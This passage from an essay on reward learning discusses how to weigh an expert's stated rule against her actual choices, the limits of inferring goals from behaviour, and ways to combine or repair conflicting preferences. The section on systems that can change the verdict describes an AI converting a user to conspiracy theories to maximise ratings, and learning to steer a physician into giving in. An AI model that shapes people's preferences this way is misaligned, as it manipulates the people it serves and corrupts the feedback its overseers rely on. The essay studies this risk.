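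Later work extends the approach but does not remove the difficulty. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds of feedback this way, including ratings, comparisons and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less doubt about a person's goals than demonstrations or corrections, because they can rank any two courses of action, including ones that begin from different situations. But the proof assumes the comparisons are correct, so it does not help the engineer find out whether her choice of B was a mistake.

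### Ten verdicts from one physician

Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, which requires the signals to be independent of one another once the person's goal is fixed. Under that condition, if one verdict for the rule raises the engineer's confidence in it from 50% to 67%, each further verdict for it would also double the odds, and ten should make the engineer nearly certain.

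Ten verdicts from one physician probably aren't independent. Suppose a third of experts always side with their stated rule, and the rest side with it 70% of the time when it is their intent and 10% when it isn't. The averages across all experts are then 80% and 40%, so her first verdict is worth the same as if every expert sided with the rule at those rates. Her next nine are worth a different amount, because her earlier verdicts are evidence of which kind of expert she is.

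| Verdicts, all for the rule | Probability that the rule is her intent, if verdicts are independent | Probability if a third of experts always side with their rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 66% |
| 3 | 89% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 57% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 51% |

If an expert sides with her stated rule ten times in a row, this mostly shows that she tends to side with her rule. On these assumptions, seven verdicts for the rule and three for her choices would be much stronger evidence of what she intends, because someone who always defers to the rule could not have produced them.

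A second physician's verdicts would not be shaped by the first one's habits, but they would reflect what the second physician wants. They help if a hospital has hired both to apply one policy. To learn what the first physician wants, the engineer does better to test whether she defers, for example by showing her sham conflicts, and then to ask her about pairs that differ in kind.

### Where the rates could come from

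The 80% and 40% are still guesses, but the engineer could measure similar rates by choosing the intent himself. He would tell 50 physicians to apply weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, show them the picks where they slipped, and count how often they side with the rule. He would teach another 50 to apply 35%, 20% and 45% from worked examples, give them a sheet that wrongly lists their weights as 60%, 30% and 10%, and count how often they side with the sheet.

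These physicians know what they were told to do. The real curator may have to work out what she wants as she goes, and she may be more attached to a rule she wrote than to one a stranger gave her. The experiment works only because the engineer knows in advance what intent the physicians were assigned, whereas he needs the curator's verdict because he doesn't know what she wants.

Researchers who test algorithms also rely on having the true preferences to check results against. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines spoken or written instructions with demonstrations. Checked against the true preferences, its method for clarifying ambiguous instructions was right 76.4% of the time on average.

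The engineer can't recover the rates from real verdicts either, because different rates can produce the same count. Suppose 100 curators each judge one conflict and 60 side with their rule. The rule may have been the intent of half of them, with 80% of that half and 40% of the other half siding with it. It may also have been the intent of all 100, with 40 giving the wrong verdict, or of none, with 60 giving the wrong verdict.

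He might instead train curators to answer in line with his formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that tried to bring people's answers closer to a chosen model by giving them extra information, training them or rewording the question. This could make verdicts easier to interpret, but a physician trained to weigh answers as the model does may no longer be reporting her own view.

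He can try a range of rates. If he is confident of the 80% but thinks the other rate could be anything from 20% to 80%, then after one verdict the rule's probability is somewhere between 50% and 80%. He should report that wide range instead of only 67%.

### What behaviour alone cannot show

The trouble with the 100 curators is an instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a set of goals plus a *planner*, which turns the goals into behaviour, mistakes included. They show that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner connects the two. The physician's picks therefore fit all of these accounts:

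| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | Well |
| Accurate answers | Badly, because length distracts her |
| Nothing in particular | She would make the same picks whatever she wanted |
| The opposite of what she seems to want | She reliably chooses against her own wishes |

More picks can't help, since each account already predicts every pick. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account fails too. The third row needs little more than a list of her picks. The fourth is about as simple as the sensible account it reverses, because it only flips the sign of her goals and of her way of pursuing them. A sensible account also has to specify each of her biases and its strength, which takes extra information. They prove that the absurd accounts are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the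 sensible one is more complex.

Their example of Alice playing poker is less absurd. She holds a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he must have the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, even though her goals are opposite.

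A milder ambiguity arises even if people choose sensibly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that behaviour can always be fitted perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. It suggests that experiments that change people's circumstances may help. Padding A or trimming B is such an experiment, but the engineer can infer goals from the result only if he assumes something about how the expert chooses.

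Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because observation can't supply them. Formally, the physician's verdict can't supply them either, because saying "I should have picked A" is more behaviour, and every row of the table can accommodate it. A physician who wants long answers, for example, might say it to sound rigorous.

The expert's verdict becomes useful when the engineer assumes that the expert is more likely to side with the rule if it is what she wants (80%) than if it isn't (40%). *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of a similar point. If two possible people would leave identical records but want different things, any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time about one of them. A direct and reliable statement of preference can distinguish them, but the records don't show that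 the statement is reliable.

The engineer has to assume only that when she sees both options, she endorses what she wants somewhat more often than what she doesn't. She doesn't have to believe that she chooses well or knows her own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann say that one can't "simply" use a person's assessment of her own rationality, because it changes with her history and with how she is asked. That is a good argument against assuming that she always endorses what she wants and never endorses what she doesn't, but it doesn't show that she endorses both equally often. They also accept that people routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

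*More Than Irrational* (2025) infers what people are doing by assuming that their mistakes come from imperfect memory, though it concedes that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic cases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers how standard methods can mistake what a person wants as a means for what she values in itself. Someone choosing a car, for example, thinks about how well it will age, so her choice partly reflects what she expects to happen later. Similarly, a physician may want long answers only as a way to help patients. Neither her stated rule nor her choices then capture her intent, and asking her to pick between the two will not reveal it, however many times she is asked.

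### Acting while in doubt

The engineer may therefore prefer a system that can act sensibly without settling what the expert intends. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) starts with the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Perhaps she said "toast" to impress her friends, or she eats cake in moments of weakness. A method that relies on her words and one that relies on her choices will each give a confident answer, and at least one answer will be wrong.

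Multiplying the probability distributions from the two sources can leave an engineer almost certain of a weight that neither source supports. Suppose he takes a physician's rule to mean that length deserves 10% of the weight, give or take 2 points, and her choices to mean 45%, give or take 2. If he treats both as bell-curve measurements of the same number, the combined estimate is 27.5%, give or take 1.4.

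Krasheninnikov and colleagues would instead spread the probability over a range of possible goals. Their method simulates agents that pursue each source's goals, mixes their behaviour in random proportions, and looks for goals that would explain each mixture. Judged by the physician's true standards, acting on any of the resulting goals does no worse on average than acting on the worse of the two sources. That helps little if both sources are bad, as they would be if she cares about completeness and neither her rule nor the fitted weights include it.

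In one toy kitchen experiment, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. A method that trusts the two sources where they agree should make dough, which cake and toast both need, but this uses up flour that could have gone into pasta. A more cautious variant, which allows each source to be wrong about different foods, kept the flour. The drawback is that a system gets less done when it allows for more kinds of error.

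The physician's system could look for an answer that does well under both readings. Suppose it can also send answer J, which scores 8 for accuracy, 7 for clarity and 7 for length.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the rule is her intent | 8.0 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Value if her choices are | 5.65 | 7.35 | 7.35 |
| Average, with the rule at 67% | 7.22 | 6.65 | 7.52 |

J scores higher than A on average, even though the rule is the likelier hypothesis and favours A. These averages assume that a point is worth the same under both hypotheses, which nobody has checked. If there is no J, the system can send A when the question is about hay fever and ask a physician when it is about chest pain. On most pairs the two sets of weights agree, so the system can proceed.

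When the system does ask, it should choose the question carefully. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that two sources of data narrow down the possible reward functions further than either alone if each rules out some that the other doesn't. According to the paper, though, most sources seem to leave similar possibilities open. The expert's verdict on A and B, like her original pick, leaves open whether she values length or completeness, because the longer answer is also the more complete one. The system would learn more from a pair in which the longer answer isn't the more complete one.

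### Systems that can change the verdict

A system that chooses its own questions can also influence the answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose standards change, partly because of what the system does. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him one, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first one scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will get the highest total by converting him if it runs for more than two steps.

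Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system and find a flaw in each. One judges everything by the person's final standards, which resembles obeying the physician's latest verdict. This takes account of what she has learned, but it also rewards the system for changing her mind by any means that works. Another uses her initial standards, which would hold her to the rule she wrote in January even if she has since found a good reason to drop it.

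One of their proposals is that the system act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as its doing nothing. Under this test, a system that currently sends B could switch to J, which is better by her rule and equally good by her captured policy, but not to A, which scores lower by her captured policy. Often no change passes the test, and then the system can't act on even a well-founded verdict. Their examples are simple and built to show that each objective can fail, so they don't show how often it would.

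An engineer can easily create this danger by accident. If he rewards the system for reducing the number of conflicts, it may learn to show the physician whichever pairs and wordings get her to give in. He can avoid the most direct form of this problem by not using her verdicts to score the part of the system that selects and words the questions.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral judgements shift over time and argues that whether a system should follow a shift depends on its cause. If people have thought harder about the information, their later judgements deserve more weight. But causes are hard to separate when the system is one of them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if people construct their preferences while they interact with a system, the system helps generate the signals it is supposed to satisfy. The engineer could limit how far the physician's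 weights may drift from those of curators who haven't been confronted. He would need no theory of which changes are good, but because the limit applies to good and bad changes alike, it would also slow down a physician who was learning something.

### Repairing preferences without asking

A system can avoid swaying the physician's answer by not asking her and instead resolving her inconsistent preferences by calculation alone. A post by niplav on the online forum LessWrong describes several ways to do this. One method draws an arrow between each pair of options to show which the person prefers, then finds the consistent ranking that reverses the fewest arrows. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one arrow produces a consistent ranking, so three rankings tie.

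Another method, *Hodge decomposition*, gives every option a score so that the differences between scores match the strengths of the expert's preferences as closely as possible. Suppose she prefers A to B by 4 points, B to C by 3, and C to A by 1. The scores are 1 for A, −1/3 for B and −2/3 for C, so the method overrides her weakest preference, for C over A. niplav tried two ways of representing inconsistent preferences over gambles like the ones Allais put to Savage, and found neither satisfactory.

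These methods find the smallest change, which may not be the one the expert would make. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that models of preferences record only the end result of a person's reasoning, which makes it hard to tell real progress from arbitrary change. Most of Linares's students felt no better represented by their repaired car rankings. The physician may prefer C to A because A leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, but by only one point because A is better written in every way. The algorithm would discard that preference first, while she would probably give up either of her other preferences to keep it.
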